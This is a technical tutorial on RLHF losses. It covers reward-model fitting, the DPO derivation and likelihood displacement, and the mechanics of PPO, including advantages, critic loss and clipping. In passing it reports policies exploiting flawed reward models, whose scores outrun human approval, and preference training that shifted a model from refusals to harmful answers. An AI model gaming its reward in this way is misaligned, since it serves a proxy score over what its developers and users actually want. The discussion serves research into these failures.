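Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the margins, so it doesn't change the loss. Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's book of the same title), describes the fit as a logistic regression on differences, in which any constant cancels. The constant can also vary by prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses score 4 and 3 for one prompt, and −2 and −3 for another. Both pairs have a loss of 0.313, and the comparisons provide no evidence that the first prompt got better answers.

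Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. Huang and colleagues shifted the reward model's output after training so that the human-written summaries had a mean score of 0. Developers can also centre the scores during training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, has a setting that adds a penalty to the loss when the mean reward is not zero. With that setting on, the logged loss may include this penalty as well as the cross-entropy, so it can start above ln 2 even when the cross-entropy does not.

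The zero point of a reward model's scores matters when a fixed reward is used alongside them. In Huang and colleagues' reinforcement learning set-up, a response without an end-of-text token gets a reward of −1, which acts as a penalty only if ordinary responses score above −1.

### Reward models trained on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues trained reward models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds per size. Each model started from the SFT model of the same size, with a new output layer, and made one pass over 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The software reads the score only at the end-of-text token. The network also outputs numbers at earlier tokens, but the loss never trains them. They are almost always negative and have no meaning as scores.

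| Parameters | Validation accuracy | Spread across seeds | Mean score on validation data | Spread across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.628 | 0.002 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.669 | 0.003 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.689 | 0.004 | 4.8 | 1.5 |

The spreads are standard deviations. Different seeds gave nearly the same accuracy but very different mean scores, as one would expect if the data determine the margins between scores but not where zero lies.

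These gains in accuracy correspond to small changes in loss. If all of a model's margins had the best single size, its loss would be 0.66 at an accuracy of 0.628 and 0.62 at 0.689. Calibrated margins of different sizes would give lower losses. A difference of a few hundredths of a nat between two reward models can therefore be meaningful.

The validation set was harder than the training set because it compared summaries from 241 pairs of policies, against 47 in training. Accuracy also varied a lot between batches of validation labels. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.508 on one batch, about the same as guessing, and 0.771 on another.

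Accuracy also varied with the labeler's confidence rating. For the largest model it was 0.795 at a rating of 1, fell to 0.581 at 6 and rose to 0.765 at 9. Huang and colleagues treat 1 as very low confidence and find the high accuracy there surprising. A simpler reading is that the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, which would also explain why no pair in the results has a rating of 5. If so, the model was less accurate on close cases than on clear ones, as we would expect from labeler noise.

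Calibration is a stricter test than accuracy. A calibrated reward model should be right 73% of the time on pairs where its scores differ by 1, and 95% of the time where they differ by 3. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the score difference, but the models were still poorly calibrated, which they attribute to the diversity of the validation set. They also compared the reward models' choices with those of GPT-3.5. The two larger models agreed with it 73% and 77% of the time, but the smallest agreed only about 40% of the time. This low agreement is odd for a model that matches human labels 63% of the time, and it could not be seen from the accuracy figures alone.

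### Deriving the DPO loss

For each prompt, RLHF seeks the policy π that maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define the policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β ln Z(x) − β D_KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

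Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it impractical to compute. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the margin, just like any other arbitrary constant. Putting the remaining difference into the pairwise loss, with the model being trained in place of π*, gives

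$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Each term inside the brackets is an implicit reward, β times the log of the factor by which the response's probability has changed since training began. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that this reward is zero for every response at the starting policy. The first DPO loss is therefore exactly ln 2 on every pair, whatever the value of β. A different first value means that the policy and the reference give different probabilities, perhaps because the software loaded the wrong checkpoint or left on dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network.

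After the first step, the loss depends heavily on β. If training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities by 5 nats, the loss is 0.474 with β = 0.1, 0.576 with β = 0.05 and 0.668 with β = 0.01. The losses of two DPO runs with different values of β are therefore not comparable, and at a small β the model can change a lot while the loss barely moves.

### A falling loss and a less probable preferred response

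The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall in two different ways. This table uses β = 0.05 and natural logarithms of the whole response's probability.

| | Start | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of preferred response | −40 | −30 | −50 |
| Log-probability of rejected response | −42 | −52 | −72 |
| Implicit reward of preferred response | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Implicit reward of rejected response | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
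| Loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

In run B, the preferred response has become about 22,000 times less probable, yet the loss is the same as in run A.

Real runs often look like run B. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the same comparisons as their reward models, in the same order and with the same settings, plus β = 0.05. The implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected summaries generally fell. An ordinary reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, so a falling score for chosen responses could just be drift. DPO's implicit reward is zero when the model gives a response the same probability as the reference model does, so a negative value means that the response has become less probable than it was before training.

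The DPO models were also worse at predicting preferences on the validation set than the explicit reward models, at all three sizes and with all four seeds. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DPO objective is harder to optimise because it has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to produce a change in reward that a reward model's output layer can make directly.

Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability the preferred response loses goes to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this fall likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They consider it benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point,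 averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability.

A small example shows how this can happen. A model scores each token by multiplying its internal state by that token's vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products. Suppose the vectors are (−1, 0.5) for "No", (−1.5, 0.3) for "Never" and (1, 0.5) for "Yes". To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", gradient descent moves the state in the direction of their difference, (0.5, 0.2). A step of that size changes the score of "No" by −0.40, "Never" by −0.69 and "Yes" by +0.60. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

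For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity using the model's hidden vectors, the internal states from which it predicts each token. They sum these vectors over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Pairs with high values contributed most to the displacement. When they used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the most similar pairs prevented this.

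*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers another explanation. It found that one step on one isolated pair raises the preferred response's probability as intended, and suggests that interference between related responses in a larger dataset can lower it instead. Interference may contribute, but it can't be the only cause, since Razin and colleagues saw the probability fall after many steps on a single prompt.

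*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that the fall is inevitable. The average log-ratio between the trained and reference models, over responses drawn from the reference model, is minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. This forces the average log-probability of the preferred responses down if they are a fair sample from the reference model, as they roughly are after it has been fine-tuned on them. But if both responses in each pair come from the reference model, the constraint applies to the preferred and rejected responses together, and the average for the preferred ones can still rise.

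### Whether the fall does harm

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) offers a more favourable interpretation. Preferred responses tend to lie near the peaks of the reference model's distribution, and the paper proposes that learning a complex preference spreads probability more evenly, which lowers those peaks as a normal part of training. The 2026 work on trustworthy systems describes nearly the opposite, a "squeezing effect" in which DPO moves probability from most responses to the single most likely one. Logging the entropy of the model's outputs would help to tell which is happening in a given run.

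The size of the fall in the preferred responses' probability seems to matter for quality. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on Reddit summaries for four epochs with β = 0.01. Of the preferred summaries that became less probable in the first epoch, 99.63% became less probable again in each of the next three. When GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries of 512 validation posts with the starting model's, the trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. So the preferred summaries were already losing probability while the model was about as good as at the start, and its quality fell later. The fall was less steady with a smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, on another dataset, where only 36% of the responses that became less probable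 in the first epoch kept falling throughout.

Pipano and colleagues explain the problem by showing that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective whose penalty covers only responses in the dataset, so the model can move probability to any other response without penalty. Under mild assumptions, the best solution to that objective gives every response in the dataset at most 1/e, or 37%, of its original probability. This result does not describe what an optimiser does before reaching that solution. Their alternative loss, SquaredPO, strengthens the penalty on a response as its probability falls. It kept the win rate at about 51% through all four epochs, which avoids the collapse but barely improves on the starting model.

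Displacement also occurs outside the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found lower probabilities for both chosen and rejected responses on a test set. The risk is probably greatest in mathematics and reasoning. Few responses to such problems are correct, so any probability a correct response loses is likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO lowered performance in these areas.

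A common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the probability of the preferred responses then largely stops falling, although it did not test the same set-up without the extra term. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, filtering out pairs with similar responses worked better than adding this term. The term also raises the starting loss. If it has a weight of 1 and the SFT loss on the preferred responses starts at 0.8 nats per token, the combined loss starts at 1.49 instead of 0.693.

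## What PPO optimises against a reward model

PPO optimises the KL-penalised objective directly, using new responses that the policy generates as it trains, whereas DPO replaces that objective with a loss on fixed pairs of responses. The objective, J(π), is the average reward model score of the policy's own responses minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, measured in nats. At β = 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues used for their Reddit summaries, a divergence of 20 nats lowers J(π) by 1 point.

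The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score changes the best policy exactly as halving β would. The scores of Huang and colleagues' three reward models had standard deviations of 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9 on validation data, so the same β constrained the policy less with the largest reward model than with the middle one. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, which makes the level of J arbitrary too, so values of J from runs with different reward models aren't comparable.

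### One iteration

PPO alternates between sampling from the policy and updating it. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed it for simulated robots and Atari games, where the simulator or game provides the reward. For language models, the reward model provides it instead, and the software has to run four networks: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the critic.

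Each iteration starts with a rollout. In each one, the policy in Huang and colleagues' runs wrote 512 summaries of up to 53 tokens, and the reward model scored each finished summary at its last token. A full run used a million summaries, or about 1,950 rollouts, and went through the 116,722 training prompts between eight and nine times.

The KL penalty applies at every token. Write s_t for the prompt and the tokens before position t, π_old for the policy that wrote the rollout, and T for the last position. The reward for token y_t is

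$$r_t = -\beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the response, these rewards add up to r(x, y) − β ln(π_old(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The average of that sum over many responses is J, so applying the penalty token by token shows which tokens incurred it without changing the objective.

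The KL penalty for a single token can be negative. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the reference gave it 0.6, the log of the ratio is −0.69, which adds 0.035 to the reward at β = 0.05. The penalty only has to be zero or more on average over the policy's own samples.

The software computes these KL penalties once, when it scores the rollout, and then treats them as constants. The penalties depend on the policy's parameters, but ignoring this dependence doesn't change the expected gradient. Differentiating the penalties would add a term proportional to the average gradient of ln π over tokens drawn from π, and that average is zero because probabilities sum to 1.

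Huang and colleagues also tried an optional step that rescales the per-token rewards to unit variance while keeping their mean, and the summaries became shorter. The rescaling may be the cause. If the rewards have mean m and standard deviation s, each reward r_t becomes r_t/s + m(1 − 1/s), where the second term is the same for every token. When m is positive and s is below 1, as can happen when a response has one good score and dozens of near-zero rewards, that term is negative, so every extra token lowers the total.

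### Values and advantages

A single score at the end of a response gives little information about which tokens raised or lowered it. The critic therefore predicts V(s_t), the total reward from token t onwards, including KL penalties. Huang and colleagues initialised their critic with the reward model's parameters, which makes its predictions a reasonable guide to quality before training begins.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) compares these predictions with what happened. It first computes a residual for each token,

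$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is the reward for the token plus the change in the critic's forecast. The prediction after the last token is zero. The advantage is then a weighted sum of this residual and all the later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

A discount factor γ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that nearly all RLHF software sets γ to 1, because the score applies to the whole response and there is no reason to discount it for early tokens. The other parameter, λ, sets how much credit a token gets for later surprises.

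The table works through a response of three tokens with β = 0.1, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (end of text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(π_old/π_ref) | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| KL charge | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Reward model score | | | 1.00 |
| Reward r_t | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Critic's prediction V(s_t) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Residual δ_t | −0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Advantage | 0.376 | 0.606 | 0.280 |

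The calculation runs backwards from the last advantage, which equals the last residual, 0.28. The second is 0.34 + 0.95 × 0.28 = 0.606, and the first is −0.20 + 0.95 × 0.606 = 0.376.

Token 1 shows what λ does. The token incurred a KL penalty of 0.10 and the critic's forecast fell after it, so its residual is negative. With λ = 0, the advantage is just this residual, and training would make the token less likely. With λ = 1, the advantage is the reward that followed, 0.92, minus the critic's prediction of 0.50. This gives 0.42, so training would make the token more likely. A high λ relies on observed rewards, which are noisy because they depend on how every later token happened to be sampled. Lowering λ reduces this noise but lets more of the critic's errors into the update.

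The best λ depends on the length of the response. At λ = 0.95, the final residual, the only one that contains the score, has a weight of 0.95⁵² or 7% at the first token of a 53-token summary. At the first token of a 1,000-token response its weight is about 10⁻²², so the training signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's forecasts. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) sets λ = 1 − 1/(αL) for a response of L tokens, a remedy adopted from earlier work on long responses. With α = 0.4, the final residual has a weight of about 8% at the first token of a response of any length.

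### The critic's loss

The critic trains on the same rollout. Its target is the advantage plus the old prediction, and its loss is the average squared error:

$$L_V = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat V_t\big)^2, \qquad \hat V_t = \hat A_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t),$$

where φ stands for the critic's parameters and V_old for its predictions when the rollout was scored. In the example, the targets are 0.876, 1.006 and 0.980. Before the first update, V_φ and V_old are the same, so the errors are just the advantages and the loss is 0.196.

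The loss reported for the same critic depends on the software. Lambert's sample code halves the squared error, which gives 0.098. Huang and colleagues multiply the value loss by 0.1 when they add it to the policy loss, so without the halving, this critic would add 0.020 to the combined loss. They also clip the critic's predictions. Lambert's version of clipping computes a second error from a prediction kept within 0.2 of the critic's prediction at rollout time, and reports the larger of the two errors.

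A small value loss is also weaker evidence that the critic is accurate when λ is below 1, because the targets then contain the critic's own earlier predictions. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. With targets computed at λ = 0.99, the critic soon explained nearly all the variance in them, yet training remained unstable. When they used the final reward as the target instead, training became more stable and the fraction of variance explained fell to a believable level.

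The software then uses the advantages to update the policy. Huang and colleagues first whitened the advantages across the batch, then took four gradient steps on the surrogate objective. This objective multiplies each token's advantage by its probability ratio, and a token's term stops increasing once the ratio has moved more than 20% from 1. The software then discards the rollout and generates the next one with the updated policy.

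### The best possible policy

As in the DPO derivation, the best policy π* is proportional to π_ref e^(r/β), and the objective for a single prompt equals β ln Z − β D_KL(π‖π*). The maximum is therefore β ln Z, and any other policy falls short of it by β times its KL divergence from π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole sequence of states and actions.

Suppose there are only two possible responses, with scores of 0 and 1, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 0.5. The exponential terms are 1 and e² = 7.39, and Z is their average, 4.19. The better response gets a probability of 3.69/4.19 = 0.881.

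| Probability of the better response | Average score | KL from reference, nats | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.082 | 0.659 |
| 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.717 |
| 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.495 | 0.703 |
| 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.653 |

The maximum, 0.717, equals β ln Z = 0.5 × ln 4.19. Beyond it the average score keeps rising, but the KL penalty rises faster.

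At the values of β that developers use, the best policy is usually much further from the reference than this. If the reference model's responses to a prompt have normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the best policy raises the average score by σ²/β and is σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference. With σ = 1 and β = 0.05, that is 20 points and 200 nats. Real scores would not stay normally distributed that far out, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, Huang and colleagues considered 50 nats high for their summaries, so developers probably stop a run with a small β well before the policy reaches the optimum.

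That would help to explain a finding that *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites. At the same divergence, an explicit KL penalty produced a higher reward model score than early stopping, but did not improve the quality that the score is meant to measure. If so, the length of a run may matter as much as β.

### The objective as Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the likelihood of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the two-response case, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 7.39 to 1 in favour of the better response, so the posterior odds are also 7.39 to 1. The smaller β is, the stronger the evidence the reward provides.

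*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives an example in which the evidence is that a response is inoffensive. The reward is the log-probability that the response is inoffensive, with β = 1. The best policy is then the reference model's distribution over responses, conditioned on the response being inoffensive. Suppose the reference model writes only two responses, equally often, and they have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being inoffensive. The best policy writes the first 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. Training is a form of variational inference, a search among the distributions the model can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

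Without the penalty, the best policy in this example would write the first response every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward model and good exploration, because maximising the reward puts all the probability on the highest-scoring responses. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, since it fails without the divergence term, while some methods that minimise a divergence work well without using reinforcement learning.

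The first part of that argument is convincing for a reward model, because its scores rarely tie. It is less convincing for a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, where thousands of different correct solutions may all score 1, so maximising the score doesn't favour one over another. We also can't use the equivalence to show that one description is better, because both have the same optimum and gradient.

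Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why the average score rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022. The normal distribution used above may partly explain it. The gain in score there is σ√(2 D_KL), so the pattern would follow if training passed through the best policies for smaller and smaller values of β, but the example doesn't show whether real training does this.

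### Four quantities and one gradient

A PPO run involves four quantities that people often treat as one.

| Quantity | Where the number comes from | Why it can differ from the one above | Does the policy update differentiate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people want | Human judgements of the policy's responses | | No |
| Reward model score | A network fitted to earlier comparisons | The network makes errors, especially on unfamiliar responses | No |
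| KL-penalised objective | Average score minus β times the divergence | It also favours responses that the reference model finds likely | No |
| Clipped surrogate | Advantages and probability ratios on one rollout | It uses the critic's estimates, rescaled advantages and responses from an older policy | Yes |

The gradient reaches the policy only through the probability ratios in the surrogate. It cannot pass through the reward model's score, because the reward model scores tokens sampled at random from the policy. PPO treats the advantages as constants during the update and does not change the reward model or the reference model.

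At the start of each rollout's updates, the surrogate's slope estimates the slope of the penalised objective, up to any rescaling and the critic's errors. As with the one-parameter model earlier, the match does not extend to the surrogate's value, which estimates none of the other three quantities.

The word "surrogate" can add to the confusion because it has two meanings. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the reward model a surrogate objective because it stands in for human preferences. Here, as in Schulman and colleagues' work, the term means the quantity that PPO maximises on a single rollout.

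The reward model's score can rise much faster than people's approval. For one Reddit post, Huang and colleagues' largest reward model gave 2.87 to a summary from a PPO-trained model and −1.66 to the human-written one. Read as log odds, that difference implies a labeler would choose the PPO summary 99% of the time. Across the validation posts, GPT preferred summaries from their best PPO model, with 6.9 billion parameters, to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The penalised objective can also mislead. Two of their 1-billion-parameter runs reached unusually high values of this objective, but GPT preferred the summaries from those runs less than 20% of the time.

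### Clipping and the KL penalty

PPO for language models restrains the policy in two ways. Clipping limits how much the policy can gain by moving away from the policy that generated the last rollout. The KL penalty increases with the policy's distance from the reference model, which stays fixed for the whole run.

Clipping alone doesn't prevent slow drift. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.01 and rises by 20% on each rollout, which is within the usual limit. After 20 rollouts its probability is 0.38, and clipping has never taken effect. But at β = 0.05, the KL penalty now subtracts 0.18 points from the reward each time the policy uses the token.

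The KL penalty does little to prevent a large policy change during the updates on one rollout. It is already part of the advantages, so it stays the same through all those updates, however far the policy moves. The penalty doesn't reflect the change until the next rollout, so PPO relies on clipping to limit the policy's movement in the meantime.

Schulman and colleagues also tested PPO with a different KL penalty in place of clipping. This penalty measured the distance from the previous policy, so it limited the size of each update, as clipping does. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 the best result, clipping at 20% averaged 0.82. The best KL penalty, whose coefficient doubled or halved after each update to keep the divergence near a target, averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39. These results support clipping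 as a way to limit update size, at least for small networks that control robots, but they are not evidence about the penalty for leaving a reference model.

In practice, one or both restraints may be inactive. Lambert reports that developers often take only one gradient step per batch. The policy being updated is then the same one that generated the batch, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Tülu 3 used four passes over each batch for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. DAPO, a recipe for training reasoning models, takes 16 gradient steps per batch, so clipping matters much more.

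Many reasoning runs also turn off the KL penalty. If such a run takes one step per batch, PPO's clipping has no effect either, and only the learning rate and the length of the run limit how far the policy moves.

### PPO in 2025 and 2026

PPO was the dominant method in early large-scale RLHF, including InstructGPT. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun still calls it an important baseline in open-source work, although its example, Llama 2, dates from 2023. The survey lists three drawbacks: the policy can exploit a flawed reward model, the KL penalty is hard to tune, and repeated sampling with a critic takes a lot of compute.

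The extra compute and memory a critic needs have encouraged developers to use methods without one. Lambert describes growing use of simpler policy-gradient methods, particularly GRPO for reasoning models, where the reward often comes from checking an answer. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped surrogate but replaces the critic with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt. So a 2026 training log may contain a PPO-style loss even if the developers never trained a critic or a reward model.

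Some researchers have returned to using critics for long responses. Qi and colleagues combined several fixes, including limiting value predictions to the range of possible rewards and not whitening advantages. With the same total number of responses, their method matched or beat a group-based baseline while using one response per prompt instead of 16. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters.

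Their method is not quite PPO, though, because it limits the change in each token's probability instead of the ratio of the new probability to the old. In the test on 1,460 problems, training was stable with this limit, but with the standard clipped objective the training reward rose and then collapsed. A 20% limit on the ratio lets one token's probability rise from 0.001 to only 0.0012 but lets another's rise from 0.80 to 0.96, so it allows much smaller changes for rare tokens than for common ones. The rewards in these experiments came from checkable answers and grading rubrics, with no KL penalty, so the results don't show whether the same changes would help against a reward model trained on human comparisons.

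## Why PPO's reported loss stays near zero and can be negative

PPO's policy loss starts at or near zero on every rollout, usually falls slightly below zero over the next few updates, and returns to zero when a new rollout begins. A negative loss points to a bug in pretraining, but it is normal in PPO when updates are working. This pattern can repeat for thousands of rollouts while the reward rises.

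### The clipped surrogate with its sign flipped

Write ρ_t for a token's probability ratio, which is its probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability when the old policy sampled it. Over a batch of N tokens with advantages Â_t, the loss is

$$L_{\text{PPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\min\!\Big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big).$$

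The clip function returns ρ_t if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. ε is often 0.2. Schulman and colleagues write the average without the minus sign, as an objective to maximise. *Lecture 4*, from the teaching material for Lambert's RLHF Book, flips the sign to give a loss to minimise, as pretraining code does. A policy that makes good tokens more likely and bad ones less likely raises the surrogate and lowers the loss.

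The effect of the minimum depends on the sign of the advantage. If the advantage is positive, the token's term increases with the ratio until the ratio reaches 1.2, then stays flat. If the advantage is negative, the term increases as the ratio falls to 0.8, then stays flat. The term is not clipped when the ratio moves in the wrong direction. For example, a token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 1.3 contributes −1.3 to the surrogate instead of the clipped value, −1.2. Schulman and colleagues call the result a pessimistic bound because it ignores changes in the ratio only when they would improve the objective.

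### Whitening and the zero at the first update

Before the first update on a rollout, the policy is still the one that wrote the responses. Every ratio is 1, clipping has no effect, and the loss is minus the average advantage. Most PPO software whitens the advantages first:

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \bar A}{\sigma_A},$$

where Ā is the batch mean and σ_A the standard deviation. The whitened advantages average zero, so the loss is zero too.

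The model can still have something to learn when the loss is zero, because the loss is measured relative to the current policy. Take the earlier one-parameter model, which answers "yes" with probability p = 0.5, and give "yes" an advantage of +1 and "no" an advantage of −1. The loss is zero, but raising θ increases the log-probability of "yes" at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of "no" at the same rate, so the slope of the loss is −0.5.

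Whitening can reverse the sign of an advantage. The three-token response in the previous section had advantages of 0.376, 0.606 and 0.280. If those tokens were the whole batch, whitening would change the advantages to −0.33, 1.35 and −1.03, and training would make the first and third tokens less likely even though they did better than the critic expected. Qi and colleagues object to such sign changes because they can hamper exploration. Subtracting the same number from every advantage leaves the expected gradient of the first update unchanged, so the objection is stronger for later updates, where clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently.

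They mainly object to dividing by σ_A. As a policy nears its best possible performance, its advantages shrink, and the updates ought to shrink with them. Whitening scales the advantages back up, along with any noise in them. If the one-parameter model gets a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", then at p = 0.99 the whitened advantages are +0.10 for "yes" and −9.95 for the rare "no". The division makes the loss ten times as steep at this point, compared with twice as steep at p = 0.5.

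When Qi and colleagues removed whitening in their test on 1,460 problems, the training reward was about the same, and accuracy on the held-out test, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, stayed higher. In other set-ups, removing whitening may make less difference than the argument suggests. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which undoes some of the shrinking that raw advantages are supposed to provide. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports that an older study of robotics tasks also found that whitening made little difference to performance.

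### Four tokens after an update

Suppose ε is 0.2 and a batch has four tokens with whitened advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. After some updates, their probability ratios are 1.10, 1.30, 0.90 and 0.70.

| Token | Advantage | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Term after clipping | Still affects the gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | Yes |
| 2 | +1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.20 | No |
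| 3 | −1 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 | Yes |
| 4 | −1 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.80 | No |
| Average | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 | |

The loss was 0 when all the ratios were 1, and it is now −0.15. Without clipping it would be −0.20.

Tokens 2 and 4 have moved past the limits, so small changes in their probabilities no longer affect the loss. Clipping did not keep them within the limits. A single step can overshoot, and an update that raises token 1's probability can also raise token 2's, because all the tokens share the same parameters. Beyond the limits, the gradient vanishes only for tokens that have moved in the direction their advantage favours, although *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) says that gradients vanish entirely there. If token 4's ratio were 1.3 instead, it would keep its full gradient and training would push it back down.

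Their alternative replaces the clip with a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio's distance from 1:

$$\rho_t\hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho_t-1)^2.$$

For the four tokens above, this gives a loss of −0.075, half the size of PPO's. Both calculations use the same policy and advantages, so loss values from the two methods aren't comparable.

### How low and how high the loss can go

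For mean-zero advantages, the PPO loss cannot fall below −ε times the average absolute advantage. If Â_t is positive, its term is at most (1 + ε)Â_t. If Â_t is negative, its term is at most (1 − ε)Â_t. Both limits equal Â_t + ε|Â_t|. Averaging over the batch gives

$$L_{\text{PPO}} \;\ge\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \hat A_t \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\sum_t |\hat A_t|,$$

and the first term on the right is zero when the advantages average zero.

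In the four-token example, the loss would reach its floor of −0.2 if tokens 1 and 3 also moved as far as the clip allows. The advantages in any whitened batch have a variance of 1, so their average absolute value is at most 1 and the loss can't go below −0.2 with the usual ε of 0.2. If the advantages follow a normal distribution, their average absolute value is 0.80 and the floor is −0.16. Typical losses are much closer to zero, because reaching the floor would require every token's probability to move at least 20% in the right direction, which won't happen with sensible step sizes.

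Clipping sets no matching upper limit on the loss. Suppose a token with an advantage of −1 had a probability of 0.001 when the policy sampled it, and an update on similar tokens raises that probability to 0.5, making the ratio 500. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, this one token raises the loss by 0.05, which may be more than all the other tokens together have lowered it. The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the original probability, but in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, some sampled tokens have tiny probabilities. A sudden positive spike in the policy loss is therefore more informative than its ordinary level, since it usually means that some tokens with negative advantages have become much more likely.

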